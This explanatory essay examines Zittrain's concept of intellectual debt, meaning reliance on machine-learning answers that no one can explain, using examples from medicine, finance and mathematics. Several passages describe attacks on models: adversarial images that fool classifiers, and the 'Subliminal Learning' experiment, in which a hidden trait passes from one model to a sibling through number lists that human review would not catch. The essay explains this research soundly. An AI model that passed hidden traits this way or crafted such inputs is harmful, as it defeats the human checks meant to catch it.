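# Intellectual debt: Jonathan Zittrain's warning about machine-learning answers that work without explanation

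## What is intellectual debt, and how does it resemble technical debt?

People take on intellectual debt when they use an answer that works without knowing why it works. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of international law and of computer science who studies the governance of artificial intelligence, gave it that name in July 2019, in two essays about machine learning.

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To make software that recognises cats, a programmer collects pictures that people have already labelled "cat" or "not cat", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels. The result is a model, which turns an input (a new picture) into an answer ("cat"). Zittrain's other examples were storm forecasts and a system that predicted, better than the best physicians, whether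 a patient with pulmonary hypertension would live another year. Such models work from statistical associations in their data. Often nobody, including the builders, can trace a model's answer to reasons a person could follow, and such a model is called opaque.

Zittrain set out the idea in three texts. The shortest, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, appeared in The New Yorker on 23 July 2019. A longer essay, *Intellectual Debt* (2019), followed on Medium a day later and became the basis of a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, *Intellectual Debt* (2022). In a footnote to the chapter, Zittrain calls the magazine piece "a derivative version", although it was published first. In all three texts he gives the same reasons for worry and proposes the same public balance sheet of unexplained answers. The New Yorker piece never mentions technical debt, the engineers' name for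 the extra work that quick fixes create later. The longer version introduces it as a "sibling" of intellectual debt and spends several paragraphs on it.

### Answers first

Zittrain opens with the example of modafinil, a drug sold as Provigil that keeps people awake. According to the leaflet in the box, its mechanism "is unknown". This can happen because drug companies try many substances on cells or animals, pick out the ones that help without obvious harm, and test those on people. A substance can pass every step without anyone learning what it does in the body. Zittrain calls this pattern of discovery "answers first, explanations later". He uses "theory" to mean the missing explanation, an account of cause and effect that explains why the answer holds and when to expect it to fail.

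Zittrain accepts that some intellectual debt is reasonable. Only a "consummate pedant", he writes, would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he argues that machine learning spreads the practice of relying on unexplained answers, once confined to a few fields, especially medicine, to almost every other field.

The longer essay also has a narrower formulation, in which people take on the debt when they accept a machine's answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them". A hospital that relies on an unexplained model while its researchers search hard for the explanation is in debt under the first formulation, but arguably not under the second. The first seems better, since Zittrain counts aspirin as a debt until the year when, by his account, somebody explained it.

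### Aspirin, and paying in stages

Aspirin was discovered in 1897, and Zittrain writes in the New Yorker that no one "convincingly" explained how it works until 1995. In the longer version, he omits "convincingly". His source is *How aspirin works* (1995), a campus report in the University of Chicago Chronicle on research led by the biochemist Michael Garavito. The report begins by calling aspirin's action a mystery "until now", but two paragraphs later it takes for granted that aspirin works by inhibiting an enzyme that produces prostaglandins, hormone-like messengers involved in inflammation.

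In 1971, John Vane showed that aspirin and its relatives inhibit the enzyme now called cyclooxygenase, according to the review *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (2003). The finding explained why these drugs relieve pain, fever and swelling, and also why they share side effects. Prostaglandins protect the stomach lining and help the kidneys function, and a drug that stops their production takes away that protection.

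Some twenty years later, researchers found that the enzyme comes in two forms. One works in nearly all cells and performs routine protective functions, while the body makes the other mainly during inflammation. Garavito's team, which took six years to learn to grow crystals of the enzyme, then used them to find that its raw material must pass through a tunnel inside it. Aspirin splits in two and permanently attaches one part of itself inside the tunnel, which blocks the protective form completely and the inflammatory form only partly.

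So aspirin's intellectual debt lasted 74 years before researchers explained a large part of how the drug works, while Zittrain's dates suggest 98 years without any such progress. Each discovery was useful in a different way. After 1971, doctors could expect stomach trouble from any drug that blocked the enzyme. The discovery of the second form gave chemists a reason to look for a drug that blocked one form and spared the other, and the structure gave them an idea of how to design it. Garavito recalled that only four years earlier, the industry's consensus had been that nobody could build a better aspirin.

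This complicates Zittrain's account, in which a debt is either outstanding or paid off. How much explanation people still need depends on what they want to do with the answer. A patient with an ulcer needed only Vane's explanation, whereas a chemist designing a replacement for aspirin needed Garavito's.

### Technical debt

Zittrain explains technical debt through two disasters. In summer 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) applied a routine patch to its transaction-processing software. Millions of customers could not withdraw money, make payments or check their balances, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. The bank needed days to find the fault, reconstruct corrupted data and replay the transactions in the right order. Zittrain argues that banks are prone to such failures because they computerised early. Their core systems still run on COBOL, a programming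 language from the 1960s, and engineers have since connected those systems to websites, phone apps and other banks.

The other case is the Boeing 737 Max, which regulators grounded worldwide after two crashes. Boeing wanted a more efficient jet without a full redesign, so it put more powerful engines on the existing 737. The new engines tended to push the nose up, which could stall the aircraft, so Boeing added software to push the nose down. Pilots then had to know what to do if the software acted on a faulty sensor reading. Zittrain notes that his account relies on early press analysis.

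In Zittrain's account, Boeing's trouble came from a shortcut that forced further shortcuts. The RBS case is much closer to intellectual debt, because the main problem there was that people could no longer easily work out how the system fitted together.

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on software for managing short-term securities. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote, adding that a little debt speeds development if programmers promptly repay it by rewriting the code. The immature code he had in mind might work fine and satisfy the customer, but too much of it would make a program "unmasterable".

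Seventeen years later, in the video *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham complained that bloggers had confused his idea with writing code poorly now and fixing it later. By debt, he said, he meant the gap between what the program expressed and what the programmers had since learned about their subject. If a team keeps adding features without closing that gap, he said, the program eventually contains no understanding at all, and all the effort spent on it goes to interest. The 1992 report had already described rewriting as the consolidation that is "key to understanding".

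Cunningham's meaning is thus closer to Zittrain's idea than Zittrain's own account of technical debt is. But Cunningham's programmers have already learned something that their program does not yet reflect, and they can clear the debt by revising the program. An opaque model gives right answers that no one can explain, so clearing the debt requires someone to discover the explanation.

Common usage of "technical debt" has since shifted towards messy code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that blamed technical debt when simple changes kept breaking its product. When questioned further, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Storey, a software engineering researcher, uses "technical debt" for problems in the code and "cognitive debt" for the loss of shared understanding.

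### Debt in machine-learning systems

Engineers at Google applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning four years before Zittrain's essays, and he cites their paper. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued that teams can build and launch these systems quickly and cheaply, but that maintaining them is difficult and expensive. One cause is entanglement. A model weighs its inputs together, so changing one can alter the influence of all the others. Another cause is what they call undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. An engineer who improves the model may therefore damage those systems.

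Their example shows how a forgotten input can cause damage much later. A company renumbers its products and, to ease the change, leaves both old and new numbers among the model's inputs. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers.

A careful team could avoid nearly all of this. It could register every consumer and prune every useless input, and still have no idea why the model's answers are right. That is a fair way to separate technical debt from intellectual debt, though one item on the Google list counts as both. If two inputs rise and fall together and only one is the cause, training may credit the wrong one, and the model will work until the inputs stop moving together. In an earlier version of the paper, which Colyer summarised in *Machine Learning*, the engineers counted such non-causal correlations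 as "another source of hidden debt", and the problem they describe is the lack of a theory.

### How well the comparison fits

Technical debt usually has an owner. RBS ran its own software, and Boeing designed its own jet. Zittrain argues that intellectual debt may have no owner, because it can build up "in the interstices where systems bump into each other" even when nobody has formally connected them. He describes society as the borrower. The two kinds of debt do differ in this way, but less than he suggests. Sculley and colleagues count as technical debt a feedback loop that belongs to no single company, in which two investment companies' stock-prediction models influence each other through the market. Some intellectual debt can also be traced to a particular product, as when a manufacturer states in a drug's leaflet that its mechanism is unknown.

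A month before the essays, Zittrain told a conference at Harvard Medical School, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," as HealthExec reported; Mathias (2019), in *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?*, dates the remark to 18 June. He meant that machine learning turns up everywhere although no one explicitly installed it, and that any latent harm may emerge when it is too late to remove it all. He used the comparison again in the longer essay, and in the Harvard Gazette in November 2020, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2020).

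The comparison to asbestos shows, as the word "debt" does not, that people can come to depend on a model while hardly deciding to. A borrower chooses to take out a loan, but a hospital may come to rely on a model that arrived inside some other product. The comparison leaves out the hopeful part of the idea, though. Understanding asbestos better does not make it safe to leave in a crumbling ceiling, whereas finding the theory behind an unexplained answer can let people keep using the answer with more confidence.

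Unlike financial debt, which the borrower agrees to and then repays, both technical and intellectual debt can harm people who never agreed to take them on. The man in jail had not agreed to RBS's technical debt. Nor do patients agree to be the ones who reveal that two drugs interact badly, though Zittrain notes that such interactions are usually discovered this way.

The comparison is weakest on interest. Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to a well-organised program but takes six in a confusing one. The extra two days are the interest. Programmers lose time like this whenever they change the software, so they have some chance of noticing. Someone who takes modafinil loses nothing day to day because the drug's mechanism is unknown. Intellectual debt therefore looks more like an uninsured risk than a loan, since an unexplained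 answer may do no harm for years and then do it all at once when it fails.

Testing is the closest equivalent to regular interest. People often don't understand how drugs work, so they have to test for bad interactions that they could otherwise predict. Zittrain writes that the number of tests "must scale exponentially" as unexplained drugs multiply. This is true if every combination matters, because n drugs have 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is over a million for twenty drugs. If only pairs matter, there are n(n − 1)/2 to test, or 190 for twenty drugs. That number still grows quickly, but roughly with the square of the number of drugs rather than exponentially.

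No one can state the size of a technical or intellectual debt. *Unintended associations of the technical debt metaphor* (2017) quotes the observation that financial debt has two well-understood dimensions, the amount owed and the cost of repaying it over time. Technical debt has no usable measure of either. Sculley and colleagues concede that the metaphor provides no strict metric, and warn that a team's speed doesn't prove that its debt is low. Intellectual debt is even harder to measure, because what is owed is a theory that nobody has found yet.

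A bank can repay technical debt by replacing its core software if it spends enough, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia did when it paid consultants hundreds of millions of dollars. Repaying intellectual debt requires a discovery, which money can't guarantee. Zittrain accepts that people never repay some intellectual debts, and he takes seriously the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that parts of nature may be predictable without reducing to any theory a person could state. If Weinberger is right, "debt" is the wrong word for those cases, since there is no theory to repay it with.

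De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, make a related objection to the term "technical debt" in machine learning. They write that "debt" "implies a clean, debt-free state is achievable". They think it is not, because a model in use changes what it predicts. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases by a model's score, the ranking affects which witnesses investigators interview and which evidence they analyse, and so which cases turn out to be strong. On this view, feedback loops are inherent in applying machine learning and cannot be removed by cleaning up the system.

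The objection partly fails against the Google paper, since Sculley and colleagues say only that debt "needs to be serviced", not that a team can clear it. Aspirin also shows that a repayment can be worthwhile even if it isn't the last. The objection is stronger against intellectual debt in models that keep learning from a world they have changed. Suppose the prosecutor's office worked out why last year's scores were accurate. Once it retrained the model on cases that the old scores had influenced, it would have to check whether the explanation still held, and check again after the next retraining.

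## Why would answers that are usually right be dangerous?

People come to trust a tool that is nearly always right and build other things on it, so its rare failures can do more damage than those of a tool that often fails, which people soon stop relying on. Zittrain compares its users to a chicken that expects the farmer to keep bringing feed because he has always done so. He worries that nobody can foresee how an unexplained answer will fail, that unexplained systems will affect one another, and that researchers will lose interest in explanations.

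### Failures that nobody expects

In 2017 LabSix, a group of students at MIT, altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that people still saw a cat. Google's image classifier, Inception, put the probability that the picture showed guacamole at 99.99%, as Zittrain recounts in The New Yorker. The group also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier labelled it a rifle. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In 2019 a team from Harvard Medical School and MIT used the same technique to reverse a model's classification of a skin lesion as benign or malignant, and Zittrain feared that someone might do this to collect insurance payments.

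Zittrain argued that Inception could be fooled because it had no theory of what makes a cat a cat. He thought a system with a theory that included whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least fail only where people might fail too.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued more specifically that a model relies on real statistical patterns that people can't see, and that an attacker can change those patterns while leaving the visible ones alone. They made invisible changes to pictures until a model misjudged them, then relabelled each picture with the model's wrong answer, so that an obvious dog might be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that really do go with cats.

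This supports Zittrain in one respect, because a high score on ordinary pictures doesn't show which clues a model is using. But it suggests that explaining a weakness may not remove it. Five years later, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with a model that classified 74% of small photographs correctly under a standard attack. The best models classify the same photographs almost perfectly when nobody has tampered with them.

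Most people who use a model will never meet an attacker, so its ordinary mistakes matter more to them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when they had four tries. But when a family counted only if the model got all four variants right on all four runs, the same five averaged 86%.

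Passing a family in this way takes sixteen right answers. If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would get all sixteen right only 52% to 72% of the time. The five models passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families, so their mistakes must cluster in particular questions. That makes the failures somewhat easier to foresee, because someone who found those questions would know where to distrust the model.

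Clustering also affects how errors build up over a long task. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with this accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if its small errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, and with independent errors, the model would fail more often than not once a task reached 23 steps. Because errors cluster, this estimate is too pessimistic for many tasks, and far too optimistic for a task containing a step that the model nearly always gets wrong.

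The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to a person, given what else the model can do. They were collecting the kind of surprising failure that Zittrain had in mind. The exam shows that such failures persist in the best models, but not that they are common or that a missing theory causes them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

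Zittrain also writes that someone without an independent judgement of the answer has no way to tell that a model has misfired. A second model may not provide that judgement. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed on 461 of 2,876 visual questions (16%) in each of three runs. For counting questions, the share was 62%. If two models gave different wrong answers to such a question, the disagreement could still alert a user to a problem, but neither model would supply the right answer.

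People are not always a better check. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the pooled human participants in every category of spatial question about real scenes, although people did better than all the untrained base models on simulated ones. The comparison is rough because participants and models answered different subsets of the questions. But the human mistakes had an obvious pattern. On questions about depth where a movement had changed the answer, people scored only 54%, and every wrong answer was the one that had been right before the movement. Someone who knows this can tell in advance when to double-check a person's answer. This fits Zittrain's suggestion that human mistakes follow familiar patterns.

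### When the human judges step back

Zittrain expects institutions to "stand down" human judges as models prove accurate, which would leave nobody able to notice when a model fails. The most direct evidence on this comes from medicine, and it is mixed.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

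Differences between the patients might explain some of the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes an adenoma less likely, but more of them were men, which makes one more likely. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other factors, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that some might have influenced the findings.

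A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from the starting rate.

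Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Even so, it would still be a problem for a hospital that uses such software routinely and has to manage without it during a breakdown. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, since some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

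Zittrain's argument depends on whether doctors become worse at catching the software's own mistakes, which neither study measured. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. He treats these experiments and the Polish study as signals that need further testing.

The same review describes a large trial in which hospitals did rely less on human judges, with good results. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two doctors. AI support cut the doctors' reading work by 44%. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading, and slightly fewer cancers were found between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76).

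The researchers learned this without a theory of the model, by counting the cancers that appeared later. That count served as the independent judgement Zittrain asks for. Without such a check, a failure can go unnoticed. Sánchez reports that a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed the problem. In medicine, then, noticing a model's failures seems to depend at least as much on recording outcomes as on understanding the model.

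### Systems that collide

The second worry is that models will use each other's outputs as inputs. Zittrain imagines New York's subway, commuter trains and traffic lights all adjusting to one another, and gives a smaller, real example from Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of a used book, *The Making of a Fly*, cost $1.7 million there, and the next cheapest cost $2.1 million. He watched the prices for several days and worked out that seller A always charged 0.9983 times B's price, while seller B always charged 1.27059 times A's. A apparently had the book and wanted to offer the lowest price, while B apparently didn't have it and planned to buy A's copy if an order came in.

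Each full round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. A book that started at $100 would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds, which is about six weeks at one round a day. The prices rise without limit whenever that product exceeds 1, so with A's rule fixed, any markup by B of more than about 0.17% would have made them keep rising.

Both rules were simple, and Zittrain grants that no sophisticated machine learning was involved. The danger came from the interaction between the rules, not from opacity. He infers that thousands of machine-learning systems will be far less predictable. That is plausible, but the case supports only the narrower point that neither seller could have seen the problem just by understanding its own rule. Eisen could diagnose it from outside only because the rules were so simple. Opacity would have made the spiral harder to explain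 and stop, whether or not it made one more likely.

The "flash crash" of May 2010 also involved a readable rule in a feedback loop that nobody had designed. The crash wiped more than $1 trillion from the major US stock indices for 36 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two US market regulators, describes how a fund's program sold futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

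Zittrain returned to the crash in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 essay in The Atlantic about AI systems that act on their users' behalf. He was partly concerned about agents that people set running and then forget. That concern fits the crash better than a lack of theory does, because an agent can keep following a clear instruction long after the instruction has stopped making sense.

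Theory matters more in his comparison with drugs. The number of tests grows exponentially only if large combinations have effects that smaller ones lack. If testing pairs and groups of three is enough, twenty drugs need 1,330 tests, and knowing how the drugs work could make many of those unnecessary. Suppose the twenty drugs work through four known mechanisms, and drugs that share a mechanism interact alike. Ten tests would then cover all 190 pairs, with six tests for drugs that work differently and four for drugs that work the same way. Doctors were able to skip tests in this way once they learned why aspirin and related drugs upset the stomach.

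In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues describe the clearest case of an interaction between models that depends on opacity. They instructed a language model to favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists, which a person could have read in full without finding anything about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

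The researchers did not find the effect when the two models had different starting points. That limits the danger, since unrelated systems that interact in a market will usually have different starting points, but a company that trains one model on the output of its sibling may be using two models with the same one. This condition is a small piece of theory that engineers can use to choose which pairs of models to test first, as a shared mechanism helps with pairs of drugs. The owl preference was harmless and the researchers put it there on purpose, so the experiment shows that a hidden trait can pass between models this way but does not measure how often harmful traits do.

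### Answers in place of theories

Zittrain calls his third worry the most profound. Companies can use machine learning as easily as universities can, and they often hold more of the data. A business may be content with an answer that works, and keep both the answer and the model from academics who might want to explain it. Public funders may then start to favour answers too, drawing academics away from theory.

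His example is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on its shape. In December 2018 Mohammed AlQuraishi, who studies protein folding, wrote an essay about a new model that predicted these shapes far more accurately than researchers in his field had. He lamented the loss of theory and tried to reconcile himself to it. In an interview, he said there was "far less prestige associated with conceptual papers" than with papers that collect very large data sets.

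That remark is weaker evidence than it looks. AlQuraishi was describing an obsession with collecting data that his field had "had", so machine learning may have strengthened the habit but did not start it. The later history of protein folding also goes against part of Zittrain's prediction. Google DeepMind, the company behind the model, published the code of its successor, AlphaFold 2, in 2021, so academics did get access to the tool. The intellectual debt remained, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein but does not explain how the chain folds into it.

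Hao, Xu and colleagues provide much broader evidence in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But papers that used AI spread 4.63% less widely across a map of topics. They also led to 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how later papers cited one another.

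These findings add detail to a mechanism that Zittrain only sketched when he described his worry. If AI tools work best where data are already plentiful, each scientist has good reason to move into those areas, even if science as a whole ends up exploring less. But the study compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt it sooner, which could account for part of their success. The 4.63% difference is also small compared with the gains to individuals.

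More importantly, the range of topics that Hao and colleagues measured is a poor indicator of theory, because a field can concentrate on fewer questions and explain them better. A direct test of Zittrain's claim would measure whether papers that use AI propose and test causes less often than comparable papers that do not.

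## How has the idea been disputed and adapted?

Zittrain's critics reply that an answer needs no explanation if somebody has checked that it is reliable. David Weinberger, a technology writer and former philosophy professor, goes further, suggesting that some good answers may have no explanation that a person could grasp.

### "It works!"

In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) argues that the common complaint about machine learning, "We don't know how it works", leads people to overlook its important half, "It works!" He sees explanations as tools that people make for a purpose, and holds that being explicable is no more a property of the universe than being edible is.

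Weinberger gives the example of a coin dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The laws of physics predict its fall closely enough for any practical purpose, though an exact prediction would have to include the air stirred by nearby pigeons and the pull of distant stars. He thinks such small influences do matter in much of life, and that machine-learning models succeed because they can combine huge numbers of them without reducing them to a rule. In a 2021 essay for Aeon, he imagined a pattern of veins in the eye that signals coming arthritis only when 50 other items in the patient's health record have particular values, which in turn depend on one another. Even if such a pattern were real, a doctor could not use it without the model.

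Weinberger supports research into how models work, and calls it a powerful weapon against bias. He objects only to treating every unexplained model as a failure. Quartz reported his suggestion to regulate what a system is optimised for. A government can decide whether self-driving cars should favour speed or safety without knowing how their software works.

Weinberger's argument is weakest where he moves from the fact that a model works to the claim that the world can't be explained. He grants that something may seem inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet, but he gives no way to tell the unexplained from the inexplicable. Aspirin would have looked like a good example of something inexplicable before 1971. A model's success also proves less about the world than he suggests. De Unánue and Sobrino call a well-trained model the best available compression of the patterns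 in its data, given the inputs and method its builders chose, and they add that "best" does not mean "true".

Zittrain was answering an earlier, 2018 version of Weinberger's argument. He doesn't deny that nature may contain relationships too complex for any theory, but he argues that people will now create more of them. He imagines home insurance prices that change by the minute as an insurer's model predicts new risks, and customers who need their own AI to advise them to stay home that day. People may have to live with the complexity of the natural world, but that gives them no reason to accept complexity that an insurer introduced and could have avoided.

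He adds that a theory gives early warning, because people notice when it stops fitting and look for a better one. A fall in a model's accuracy can also give warning, but only if somebody is measuring it, and only after the model has made some mistakes.

### Tested or readable?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended opaque models in medicine in 2019. He pointed out that doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though nobody is sure why it works. He also argued that medicine's theories have often been less trustworthy than its empirical results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones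 "simply a lethal prejudice".

This is a difficulty for Zittrain, who says little about theories that are plausible and wrong. A doctor with a false theory may be more confident than a doctor with none. But London's examples show only that testing should overrule theory when the two conflict, not that a theory adds nothing once it has passed its tests. The explanation of aspirin, for example, gave doctors reason to expect stomach trouble from drugs that nobody had yet tried.

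London sets a demanding standard of proof. He would have regulators approve a model only for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Researchers would test the model on data from varied settings to look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. They would then compare it with standard care in a trial that measured patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. The Swedish breast-screening trial comes close to this standard, but the sepsis model that hospitals used before outsiders had tested it falls far short.

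*Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare* (Pande, 2020) asks for much less. Pande, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, first published the essay in The New York Times in 2018. He argues that doctors are black boxes too, since a doctor can name some of the evidence behind a diagnosis but not every hunch and memory that shaped it. He says a model is easier to examine than a brain and that people should audit it, but he doesn't say what result would count as passing.

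Berjon, in *Fear the Black Box*, thought that Pande had gone from optimism to unwarranted confidence. Pande's comparison leaves out why patients trust doctors whose minds they cannot see into. Doctors train for years under supervision, need a licence, and can lose it. They also tend to make mistakes that other doctors recognise. A model needs some substitute for all this, and London's tests are a reasonable candidate.

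Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that we don't have to choose between accuracy and readability. She says simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of past offences.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries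 will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data. If that is typical, London's choice between a readable model and an accurate one will arise less often than he supposes. But Rudin's evidence is much stronger for tabular data than for images, where she claims only that builders can make models readable in some respects without losing accuracy. She accepts that some high-stakes decision may need a fully opaque model, but says she has not yet found one.

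Rudin thinks good evidence of reliability includes being able to check the calculation the model actually performs. She doesn't accept a second model built to imitate and explain the first. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

London discusses a case in which researchers trained a neural network, a usually opaque type of model, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could understand and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, which was the prediction its data could support, and that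 the error would be to use it to decide who needs care.

That seems right, but nobody could have discovered the danger from the network's accuracy score, because the score was based on data from hospitals that already gave asthmatics extra treatment. A trial might have revealed it, possibly after some asthmatics had gone without intensive care. Someone who could read the model might have spotted it sooner. The case also counts against Weinberger's reading of "It works!", because the opaque model worked for a reason that can be stated in one sentence.

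Even a partial view inside a model can help reveal its flaws. *How Can Doctors Be Sure A Self-Taught Computer Is Making The Right Diagnosis?*, from Illinois Public Media, describes how a researcher named Zech noticed that a model for reading chest X-rays was relying on the edges of the image instead of the lungs. He could see this because the model highlighted the areas it was using. Rudin distrusts such highlights because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. They are therefore poor evidence that a model is sound, though they can be enough to reveal a flaw like the one Zech found.

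Readability doesn't remove intellectual debt, however. Rudin's three rules are easy to follow, but they don't explain why young men get arrested. Rudin separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and Zittrain's "theory" is an explanation of the world. London warns that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes. But they can at least see which associations they are relying on.

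Teachers have used this dispute in class. An online casebook has a unit called "Intellectual Debt" that puts Zittrain's New Yorker essay alongside Pande, Rudin and the Google paper on technical debt. Before Zittrain named the problem, H2O's *Internet & Society* (2019), a casebook for a spring 2019 course, had already assigned an article by Weinberger and asked when people might accept algorithms that give good results but that they can't interpret. The term has also reached ethics scholarship. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the Journal of Social Computing, has a section headed "Intellectual debt", but all its contributors belonged to a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Zittrain co-founded.

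### An answer that is certainly right

In medicine, people who lack an explanation for an answer are usually also unsure whether it is right, so it is hard to tell which problem causes the harm. In mathematics, people can be certain that an answer is right and still lack an explanation for it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized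 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks and also confirmed a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

Lean confirms that each step of the proof follows from the earlier ones, but it doesn't identify which steps explain why the result is true. Zittrain uses "why" to mean cause and effect. Numbers don't cause anything, so here it means something like the ideas that would let a mathematician anticipate the result. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish the first version and 26 days to finish the second, which specialists can realistically study.

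Helping to find a proof doesn't guarantee that kind of understanding either. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Zittrain's fear of unexpected failure barely applies here, because a theorem covers every case and nobody can construct an input that breaks it. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one Riemann meant, but the statement is a tiny part of the proof. His fear of systems colliding doesn't apply either. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption, no matter how many of them people combine.

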